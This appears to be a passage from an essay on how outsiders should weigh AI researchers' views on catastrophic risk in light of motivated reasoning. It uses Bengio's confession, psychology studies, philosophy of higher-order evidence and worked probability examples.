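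In *Change Over Time*, Lawson describes one of these studies, which varied only how long ago the past seemed. Students rated themselves on 12 characteristics, both as they were at the time and as they had been two months earlier. The experimenters asked some to think "all the way back" to the beginning of term, and others to think of the same date as the recent past. Only the first group rated their earlier selves as worse than their current selves. Ross and Wilson conclude in *Autobiographical Memory and Conceptions of Self* that the feeling of having improved is sometimes an illusion.

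In his essay, Bengio describes the time before 2023, which had ended only months earlier, as a different era of his life. On this theory, we would expect him to judge his earlier self harshly, and he does. He also admires people who can do the same, and writes that the more "curious and interested we are in our mistakes," the more we learn and grow. In 2023 he could no longer think of himself simply as someone whose work was good for the world, but thinking of himself as honest enough to say so would also protect his self-esteem. His wish to think well of himself may therefore be part of why he believes that wishful thinking once blinded him.

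The evidence for this theory is weaker than the evidence for the blind spot. Heidi Lawson tried to repeat the finding with 80 students at Gustavus Adolphus College in Minnesota, using an interval of three and a half months. The students rated their past and present selves about equally, however distant the past seemed. They did rate their past selves lower on good qualities, but not on bad ones. The experiment was small and the interval short, so it is weak evidence on its own.

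A larger test, with more than 3,000 participants, examined a related claim from the same school of research, that self-esteem affects how distant people's past successes and failures feel. The researchers found no reliable sign that self-esteem made a difference, although people who thought about their best grade did feel slightly closer to it. FORRT's *It feels like yesterday*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as mixed.

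The most serious challenge is to the idea that people criticize their past selves in order to flatter themselves. *A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,796 participants in total. The researchers reasoned that people tend to keep their good qualities and lose their bad ones, so when people think about what distinguishes their past self from their present one, they will think mostly of faults. The experiments supported this prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that people were also trying to flatter themselves.

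If the 2024 experiments are right, Bengio's memory might be lopsided even if he has no wish to look wiser than he was. If someone asked him how he was different in 2019, he would think of his neglect of catastrophic risk, which he has since given up. He would be less likely to think of the careful reading and sensible doubts that he had then and still has. Someone who relied on his account would then overestimate how much his earlier view came from wishful thinking rather than evidence.

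### How much an admission can tell us

Research on the blind spot suggests that people rarely admit to a bias, so an admission seems to be good evidence of one. But the work on past selves suggests that people may enjoy admitting to biases they have overcome, which would make an admission weaker evidence. Both could be true, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often biased people make such admissions than unbiased people do.

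Of the 91 Stanford students in the study, 79 rated themselves above average. At most about half of the 91, or 46, could have been right, so at least 33 of the 79 had overrated themselves. Only 19 admitted it, so at least 14 wrongly denied it. But nobody measured how dependable or selfish each student actually was, so we don't know how many of the 19 had in fact overrated themselves. If all of them had, an admission was excellent evidence of bias. If students who hadn't overrated themselves were just as likely to say they had, an admission was no evidence at all, even though admissions were equally rare.

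Suppose that some researchers dismissed catastrophic risk and later came to fear it. Among those whose dismissal was motivated, 20% later say so, and among those who made an honest mistake, 5% say the same because bias seems the most likely explanation. The admission is then four times as likely from someone who was biased, a likelihood ratio of 4, so a listener who began with even odds should end up 80% sure that the bias was real. But if stories about overcoming one's own blindness are so appealing that 15% of the honestly mistaken tell one, the ratio falls to 1.33 and the listener should be only 57% sure.

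Nobody knows the true percentages, but there are reasons to think the second one isn't tiny. A convert has to explain why he missed the danger and why able colleagues still miss it. He can explain both by motivated reasoning without calling anyone stupid. Bengio's version of this explanation also favours his present side, since it accounts for dismissing the risk better than for fearing it. He asks both sides to examine their emotions, but he describes in detail only the bias he believes he has overcome.

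On the other hand, Bengio hedges his admission and mixes it with ordinary reasons for his earlier view. Someone who wanted to tell a satisfying story of personal growth could have told a much better one. The hedging makes it more likely that he was trying to be accurate, but it doesn't show that he succeeded, because the students who wrongly blamed the power saw for their ratings were presumably trying to be accurate too.

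### Confessions that others can check

In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer and colleagues published in 2021, psychologists publicly said they no longer believed some of their own findings. Few researchers who lose confidence in a result do this. Because such a statement concerns a published result, other people can check it as well as judge whether the author seems sincere. If a psychologist says she tried several analyses and reported the one that worked, a colleague with her data can run the others and see whether the finding disappears. If she says her sample was too small, someone can repeat the experiment with a larger one.

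A colleague who did this would confirm the mistake and also learn something about the motive, because an analyst who picked her methods to get a particular result will have made choices that all favor that result. But the colleague could not rule out that the analyst had chosen each method for a respectable reason and been unlucky.

Parts of Bengio's account can be checked in a similar way. He says he believed that neural networks lacked ingredients needed for deliberate reasoning, and he argued this in papers he wrote before ChatGPT existed. He also says that colleagues shared his reassuring arguments. Russell's book and AI Impacts' 2016 survey confirm that many AI researchers thought catastrophe unlikely or human-level AI distant, and both were published before anyone had a change of mind to explain. So Bengio did not invent his old reasons in 2023 to excuse his neglect. These sources support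 his account of the arguments better than his account of how seriously he took the danger.

Bengio writes that he looked the other way on the possibility of misuse, but his part in the Montreal Declaration and his wish for a ban on autonomous weapons show that he was thinking about some kinds of misuse. He may have meant only catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to start a pandemic. If he meant misuse in general, he is being harsh on his former self in the way Wilson and Ross describe, and a reader who took him at his word would think him more negligent than he was.

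Hinton's case shows why records from the time matter. He later remembered not being very aware of the risks, and we would have had little reason to doubt him without the New Yorker's account of his 2015 conversation with Bostrom. That conversation is also unusually good evidence about his motive, because he volunteered his reason for carrying on while he was still doing the research.

A remark from, say, 2018 in which Bengio called catastrophic risk remote would be less useful. It would confirm that he dismissed the risk and perhaps show which arguments he relied on. But he would have said the same thing to a journalist, and believed it, whether he had weighed the evidence fairly or avoided half of it.

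Bengio's 2019 evaluation of Russell's manuscript is the document most likely to reveal more, if he wrote it down and kept it. A reader could compare it with his reports on technical papers from that year. If he examined Russell's argument about control as closely as he would a proof, and gave reasons for thinking the problem could wait, his neglect would look more like an honest misjudgement. If he praised the argument but never mentioned what it implied for a laboratory trying to make neural networks reason, that would support what he now says about himself.

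## How much a known motive should change trust in a view

If someone found notes by Bengio on Russell's manuscript that proved he had avoided the subject of catastrophic risk in 2019, the notes would settle a question about Bengio. Many philosophers would say that they had no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and that people trying to find out whether it is should ignore researchers' motives.

### Leaving motives aside

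The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, even though daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry.

C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, described a close relative of this fallacy in an essay of the 1940s and called it Bulverism. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concluded that nobody needs to refute an argument, because it is enough to assume that an opponent is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis objected that people must show that someone is wrong before they explain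 why.

Lewis's own example was a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a lot of money in the bank. This may be wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to check his sums, not study his psychology. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. If they are wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. Lewis also noticed that both sides of a dispute can use Bulver's method. Capitalists can explain why communists want communism, and communists can explain why capitalists want capitalism, but neither side learns anything about economics by doing so.

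Someone who says that LeCun dismisses catastrophic risk because he has a company to protect, or that Bengio only warns about it because he feels guilty, hasn't shown that either man is wrong. Treating a motive as a refutation is the mistake C. S. Lewis called Bulverism.

But Lewis's advice assumes that the listener can check the sums. Most people can't check whether a system that predicts the next word could come to understand the physical world. They know only that LeCun thinks it couldn't, and that others who, like him, have studied such systems for decades think it might. Ballantyne (2015) points out in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that most of what we believe comes from the word of others, and that we often reject what they tell us by attributing biases to them.

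If a customer can't see the accounts and has only his accountant's word that he is rich, he can ask whether the accountant earns a commission for good news without committing the genetic fallacy. A commission would make the accountant's word weaker evidence than the customer thought, but it wouldn't show that the customer is poor.

An expert's motives matter when a listener has to rely on the expert's word, but not when he can judge the argument for himself. Experts often make both kinds of claim in the same interview. A layman can think through LeCun's argument that gradual progress would bring small disasters before large ones, but he mostly has to trust LeCun's judgment that language models are a dead end.

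### Causes that are not reasons

The philosopher White (2010) opens *You just believe that because* with an example in which the cause of a belief is also a good reason for it. He believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. People who say "you just believe that because" usually cite a cause that is not a reason, such as the believer's upbringing or salary.

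*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the case of G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he seemed to hold his view because of where he had studied, which was no reason to think the view correct.

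According to Vavova, White thinks that a discovery like Cohen's gives no reason for doubt by itself, but only through other things, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that other intelligent people have considered the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. An outsider already knows that Bengio and LeCun disagree, so if White is right, learning about LeCun's start-up or Bengio's wish to think well of himself might add very little reason to doubt their views.

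Vavova objects that an irrelevant influence can be a problem in its own right. In one of her examples, a person learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. She should doubt the belief even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine, and whether or not she has met anyone who disagrees. White could answer that hypnosis is an unreliable way to form beliefs, which is a familiar reason for doubt. But an outsider who suspects an expert of motivated reasoning is making the same complaint, that the expert formed beliefs unreliably.

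Because LeCun and Bengio disagree, an outsider can infer that at least one of them is mistaken, but not which one. If the outsider knew that one of them had been influenced much more by what he wanted to be true, which may be the case, he would have some reason to prefer the other's opinion.

Vavova thinks an irrelevant influence on a belief should worry us only when it is evidence of error. All our beliefs have such influences, and if each were a reason for doubt, we could hardly believe anything. A researcher's bonus for optimism might be evidence that he is wrong about AI, but his having grown up in Paris usually isn't.

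Some philosophers would still excuse both Bengio and LeCun, because they think the same evidence can support more than one rational conclusion. In Vavova's example, one person cares most about how much a theory explains and another about how simple it is, so they accept different theories. Similarly, one AI researcher may put more trust in the trend of test results and another in a theory of what neural networks can't do. Each might be reasonable, and neither would need to worry about what drew him to his way of judging.

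Vavova replies that wishful thinking can also make people break their own rules. A scientist breaks his own rule if he normally looks for objections to any important claim but never looks for objections to the claim that human-level AI is a century away.

### A drugged student

Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about how well someone reasoned, rather than about the question itself. Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, considers people who get such evidence about themselves, for example by learning that they are tired, that someone has drugged them, or that other competent people disagree with them. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, adds emotional ties and implicit biases, which are closer to what Bengio describes.

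A student solves a logic puzzle and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes people bad at logic without their noticing. The drug has no connection with the puzzle, but she should become less sure of her answer. This is true even if the drug didn't affect her and her proof is perfect, because she can't tell whether it did. Yet if the proof is perfect, her answer follows from facts she already knows, and an ideal reasoner would be certain of it. Christensen thinks the most rational response in such situations can violate an ideal of rationality.

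An AI researcher with a large stake may be in the student's position. Kunda's subjects did not notice their wishes guiding them, so a researcher's feeling that she is objective is weak evidence that she is. If she has good evidence that people with her stake tend to misjudge the risk, she should become less confident, even if she has judged it well.

She also can't restore her confidence by rechecking the same reasoning and finding it convincing again. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen gives the example of someone who draws a conclusion from statistics and then learns that he is bad at statistical thinking. Looking at the same figures again wouldn't help him much, because he would be using the ability that is in doubt.

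The same restriction applies to people who judge other people's biases. Someone who thinks the danger is obvious may say that LeCun must be fooling himself, and then cite that self-deception as a reason to ignore his view that there is no danger. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd may say that Bengio must be frightened or vain. Each uses his own opinion about AI to discredit an expert, and then counts the expert's supposed bias as evidence for that opinion.

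Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, has objected that views like Christensen's can make people neglect the original evidence. Suppose two researchers study the same data, which support a 20% chance of catastrophe, but one says 20% and the other 80%. If each considers the other equally reliable, they may both settle on 50%, without giving the data any further weight. Kelly would say that their answer should be below 50%, because the two opinions cancel out and the data still support the lower figure.

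Kelly's objection matters most to the researchers themselves, who can re-examine the data. If a colleague reminds Bengio that he badly wants Scientist AI to work, Bengio can run harder tests, which would be more useful than lowering his confidence by ten points. An outsider who can't assess the tests can judge only from the 20% and 80% figures and perhaps some knowledge of the two people.

How far an outsider should discount an expert depends on how often a motive changes what the expert says, so the outsider needs to know more than that the motive exists. Similarly, the student would be foolish to lose confidence if the drug only made people slightly slower.

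### What a dismissal is worth

Nobody has measured how often AI experts are right about catastrophic risk, so all the figures below are illustrative. They show which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is real, meaning large enough to justify serious precautions. Suppose also that an unbiased expert would dismiss a real risk 30% of the time, through honest error, and an unreal one 80% of the time. Given 100 cases of each kind, she would dismiss 30 real risks and 80 unreal ones, so 30 of her 110 dismissals would be wrong. When the outsider hears her dismiss the risk, he should therefore lower his estimate of the chance that it is real from 50% to 27%.

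Now suppose the expert can't bear to take the risk seriously, so half the time she would dismiss it whatever the evidence. The rest of the time, she judges as well as her unbiased colleague. She then dismisses a real risk 65% of the time (50% plus half of 30%) and an unreal one 90% of the time (50% plus half of 80%). Her dismissal lowers the probability that the risk is real only to 42%.

This result partly supports both Lewis and the people who want to discount researchers with a stake. Someone who trusted the expert completely and lowered his estimate of the danger from 50% to 27% should raise it to 42% when he learns of her bias. A fact about her psychology raises his estimate by 15 percentage points, but only because he withdraws some of the reassurance he took from her, and he still ends up below 50%. Bias weakens a dismissal, but no amount of bias makes the dismissal evidence for the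 risk. If she would have dismissed the risk no matter what, her dismissal is not evidence either way, and he should stay at 50%.

An outsider starts with a 50% probability that the risk is real, and the table gives their probability after hearing one expert. An expert who warns has the opposite bias, towards warning.

| How often the expert would say it regardless of the evidence | After a dismissal | After a warning |
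|---|---|---|
| Never | 27% | 78% |
| A quarter of the time | 36% | 66% |
| Half the time | 42% | 59% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 46% | 54% |
| Always | 50% | 50% |

Even a badly biased group can provide good evidence if its members form their opinions separately. Three dismissals from experts who are biased half the time provide almost exactly as much evidence as one from an unbiased expert. But colleagues who want the same conclusion to be true often share arguments too, so their opinions may not be separate.

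The outsider's conclusion also depends on his initial estimate of the risk. If he had given it a 5% chance of being real, an unbiased expert's dismissal would lower that to about 2%, and a biased expert's to about 4%. He could be right to discount the biased expert's view heavily and still think the risk unlikely.

A dismissal could count as evidence for the risk only if experts dismissed it more often when it was real than when it wasn't. That might be true of a company whose own tests had shown whether its product was dangerous. Its executives might feel freer to discuss a danger they knew to be imaginary. If they would deny a real danger 95% of the time and an imaginary one only 85% of the time, a denial would raise the probability of danger from 50% to 53%. Hinton's charge that certain company heads understand the risks and don't care would, if true, be relevant here. But this reasoning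 requires that the executives know whether the danger is real, and a researcher who has persuaded himself that the danger is remote doesn't know that.

### Warnings with and against interest

Under the same assumptions, an unbiased expert would warn of a real risk 70% of the time and of an unreal one 20% of the time. Her warning is 3.5 times as likely if the risk is real, so it raises the probability of the risk from 50% to 78%. An expert who would warn regardless half the time, perhaps because his funders and friends all expect disaster, warns of a real risk 85% of the time and of an unreal one 60% of the time. His warning is only about 1.4 times as likely if the risk is real, so it raises the probability to 59%. Like a biased dismissal, a biased warning is still some evidence for what it claims, so the wish to seem important or to raise money can't turn it into evidence of safety.

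People commonly think that a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra credit. American courts usually exclude hearsay, for example, but they admit some second-hand statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if he believed them. When a researcher whose career depends on AI warns that it could kill everyone, many listeners feel that the warning must count for more than the same one from someone with nothing to lose.

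If her bias works as the model assumes, her warning is no better evidence than an unbiased expert's. Half the time she dismisses the risk regardless, and the other half she judges it fairly, so she warns of a real risk 35% of the time and of an unreal one 10% of the time. The ratio is still 3.5 because her bias halves true warnings and false alarms alike. Her warning is, however, better evidence than one from a person with a motive to warn.

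The warning gains extra weight only if bias makes the expert demand more evidence before giving it. Such a reluctant expert might warn of a real risk 40% of the time and of an unreal one 5% of the time. Compared with an unbiased expert, she gives three-quarters fewer false alarms, while her true warnings fall by less than half. She is eight times as likely to warn of a real risk as of an unreal one, so her warning raises the outsider's estimate that the risk is real from 50% to 89%. Her dismissals are less informative than an unbiased expert's, because she dismisses a real risk 60% of the time and an unreal one 95% of the time. A dismissal from her would lower the outsider's estimate only from 50% to 39%.

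Experiments on motivated reasoning give some support to this second version. Subjects in the saliva test, for example, demanded more evidence before they accepted bad news. But Bengio told Goldman about thoughts that people don't allow to arise, which fits the first version better, because someone who never thinks about the danger isn't holding the evidence for it to a higher standard. Both probably happen, so a warning against interest may deserve a ratio somewhat above 3.5, but there is no good reason to choose 8.

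The interest also has to be the one the speaker had when making the claim. Bengio's first warnings in 2023 went against decades of his own work, but today he runs a non-profit whose purpose depends on the danger. Company executives' interest is hard to identify, because even their critics disagree about whether talk of extinction is good for business.

An outsider who applies these discounts to only one side can draw very different conclusions from the same expert opinions. Suppose he hears two experts warn of the risk and one dismiss it, as with Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, and treats their opinions as independent. If he suspects none of them of bias, his belief in the risk rises from 50% to 82%. If he thinks the dismissive expert is biased half the time, it rises to 90%. If he instead applies the same suspicion only to the two who warn, it falls to 43%, and if he applies it to all three, it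 rises to 59%.

### When two warnings are not two

Those calculations treated the two warnings as independent. If they are, their ratios multiply to give 3.5 × 3.5, or 12.25, which raises an outsider from 50% to 92% if he hears nobody else. If the second expert only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 3.5, and the outsider should stop at 78%.

Bengio and Hinton fall somewhere between these limits. Bengio drew on Hinton's May 2023 talk for the argument that machines would soon overtake people, but his essay does not cite Hinton for its new timeline. So he seems to have borrowed part of the argument but not the whole conclusion.

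If half the time the second expert copies the first, and otherwise judges for himself, then after a first warning he will warn 85% of the time when the risk is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. An expert biased towards warning has the same rates, so copying an honest colleague weakens the second warning as much as that bias would, and its ratio is again about 1.4. Together the two warnings have a ratio of about 5, which brings the outsider's probability that the risk is real to 83%.

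The two men also watched the same few AI systems improve in the same few months. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 were misleadingly impressive, both men could have made the same mistake, even if neither had heard of the other. People who dismiss the risk have the same problem when they rely on the same few reassuring arguments.

Outsiders who can follow Hinton's argument about computers and brains can avoid some of this difficulty. They can ask whether computers really share knowledge so much faster than people do, and whether that would make computers more intelligent. It then doesn't matter how many famous people repeat the argument.

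### Who is in a position to confess

Researchers who confess to motivated reasoning are a skewed sample, because only people who have changed their minds have an old opinion to explain. Russell was worried early, so he has no years of neglect to account for. A colleague who examined the argument carefully in 2019 and is still unconvinced sees no mistake in his past, and neither does one who has avoided the argument for his whole career.

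Suppose 1,000 researchers dismissed the risk in 2019, 300 because they wanted to and 700 after a fair look at the evidence. New AI systems then change the minds of 20% of the fair-minded researchers but only 5% of the motivated ones. Of the 155 who change their minds, 15 were motivated. If a fifth of those 15 later admit their motive, the public hears three confessions.

Anyone who treated those three as typical would conclude that wishful thinking explained every researcher's dismissal, when it explained 30% of them. Generalizing from all 155 converts, even with full knowledge of their motives, would underestimate its role, because under 10% of them had been motivated. About 34% of the 845 researchers who still dismiss the risk are motivated, a slightly higher share than at the start, because more of the fair-minded ones have left the group.

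The share would fall under other assumptions. Someone who dismissed the risk out of fear might abandon his view suddenly when the evidence became overwhelming, while a colleague with a carefully reasoned theory of why neural networks must fail kept believing it. So an outsider can't tell from confessions whether the people who remain unconvinced are more or less biased than the converts were.

Bengio's admission is most useful as evidence about Bengio. If it is accurate, his earlier dismissal of the risk deserved less trust than it seemed to, but he has withdrawn that dismissal anyway. An outsider deciding how far to discount LeCun's view needs evidence about LeCun, or about researchers in general who still dismiss the risk.

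### Why converts persuade people

A convert's story may also persuade people far more or less than it should. In *Conversion messages and attitude change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019) tested how such stories work, using the example of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who campaigned against genetically modified crops before becoming a prominent defender of them.

In the spring of 2017, 727 American adults each watched one of three videos edited from a talk that Lynas gave to a farming conference in Oxford. In the first, which lasted a minute and a half, he only argued for genetically modified crops. He said they need less insecticide, they earn farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, farmers want them enough to pirate them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second, which was about as long, he said he used to believe the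 opposite on each point and had found out he was wrong. The third lasted more than three minutes and also explained how he had changed his mind. He had realised that he relied on science when campaigning about climate change but ignored it when campaigning against the crops, which led him to read more of the research.

Lyons and colleagues considered two explanations for why such stories persuade people. People might trust a convert more because he has sacrificed something for his new opinion, or they might find his arguments stronger. Earlier studies gave the first idea some support. Audiences find a politician more credible when he says something that hurts his own party, and in a 1975 experiment on messages against alcohol, people thought better of a reformed alcoholic than of a lifelong teetotaller.

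The results supported the second idea. People who saw either conversion video rated Lynas's arguments 0.28 points stronger, on a seven-point scale, than people who saw him simply argue for the crops. Their ratings of his credibility, which covered qualities such as honesty and expertise, were 0.02 points higher with the short conversion story and 0.13 points higher with the long one, but chance could easily explain both differences. People who thought the arguments stronger were also more favourable to the crops. The long conversion story worked no better than the short one.

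The overall effect on attitudes was small. The paths that the researchers report add up to an increase of roughly 0.08 for the short story and 0.13 for the long one, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75. But when asked whether the speaker had changed his mind, 54% of the comparison group, who had seen the first video, said yes, although he hadn't mentioned it. If half the comparison group already thought Lynas was a convert, the experiment could have underestimated how much credibility a conversion brings.

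The experiment also had no video in which Lynas stated and answered the case against the crops without saying he had once believed it. People often find an argument stronger when the speaker deals with objections, so the conversion may have added nothing. Lyons credited this two-sided form when the Annenberg Public Policy Center publicised the study. Conlin, Kumble and colleagues later studied Americans who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Their paper, *Re-Routing Persuasion*, found that two-sided conversion messages improved attitudes to vaccination more than one-sided ones did but did not directly reduce resistance to getting the vaccine.

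Few of the people who watched Lynas had strong feelings about his subject. Only 8% said they knew a lot about it, and 19% thought it very important. Lynas was also moving towards a view that the American science academies had endorsed, whereas AI researchers don't agree about catastrophic risk. So these results may not apply to people who listen to Bengio.

If they do, listeners may find Bengio persuasive because he raises the objections he used to believe and then answers them. This would be partly justified, since a good answer to an objection is useful information. But they could get the same answers from Russell, who replied to many of those objections in 2019 without describing a conversion. And a researcher who had stopped fearing AI could make the opposite case in the same way. Lyons and colleagues note that conversion stories can mislead the public as well as inform it. A story's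 value as evidence depends on how much more likely the convert was to tell it if the risk is real than if it isn't, not on how much it moves an audience.

### Weighing a researcher's view

An outsider who wants to decide how much weight to give a researcher's view could take these steps in order:

1. Separate the argument from the researcher's word. If you can check the argument, check it, and ignore who made it. Go on only with what you have to take on trust.
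2. Note how likely you think the claim is before you count this person's opinion.
3. Estimate how often someone with this person's knowledge, but no stake, would say the same thing if the claim were true, and how often if it were false. If the two figures are close, the opinion is weak evidence even without any bias.
4. Work out what the researcher would like to be true about this particular claim, at the time he or she makes it. Don't use your own view of the claim to decide who is biased.
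5. If the opinion suits the researcher, move part of the way back towards your starting estimate, but not past it. If it doesn't, treat it as you would an unbiased expert's, and give it a little more weight only if you have reason to think that he or she demanded unusually strong evidence.
6. Before you add a second expert, find out whether he or she reached the view separately.
7. Repeat the same steps, with the same suspicion, for a researcher whose conclusion you like.
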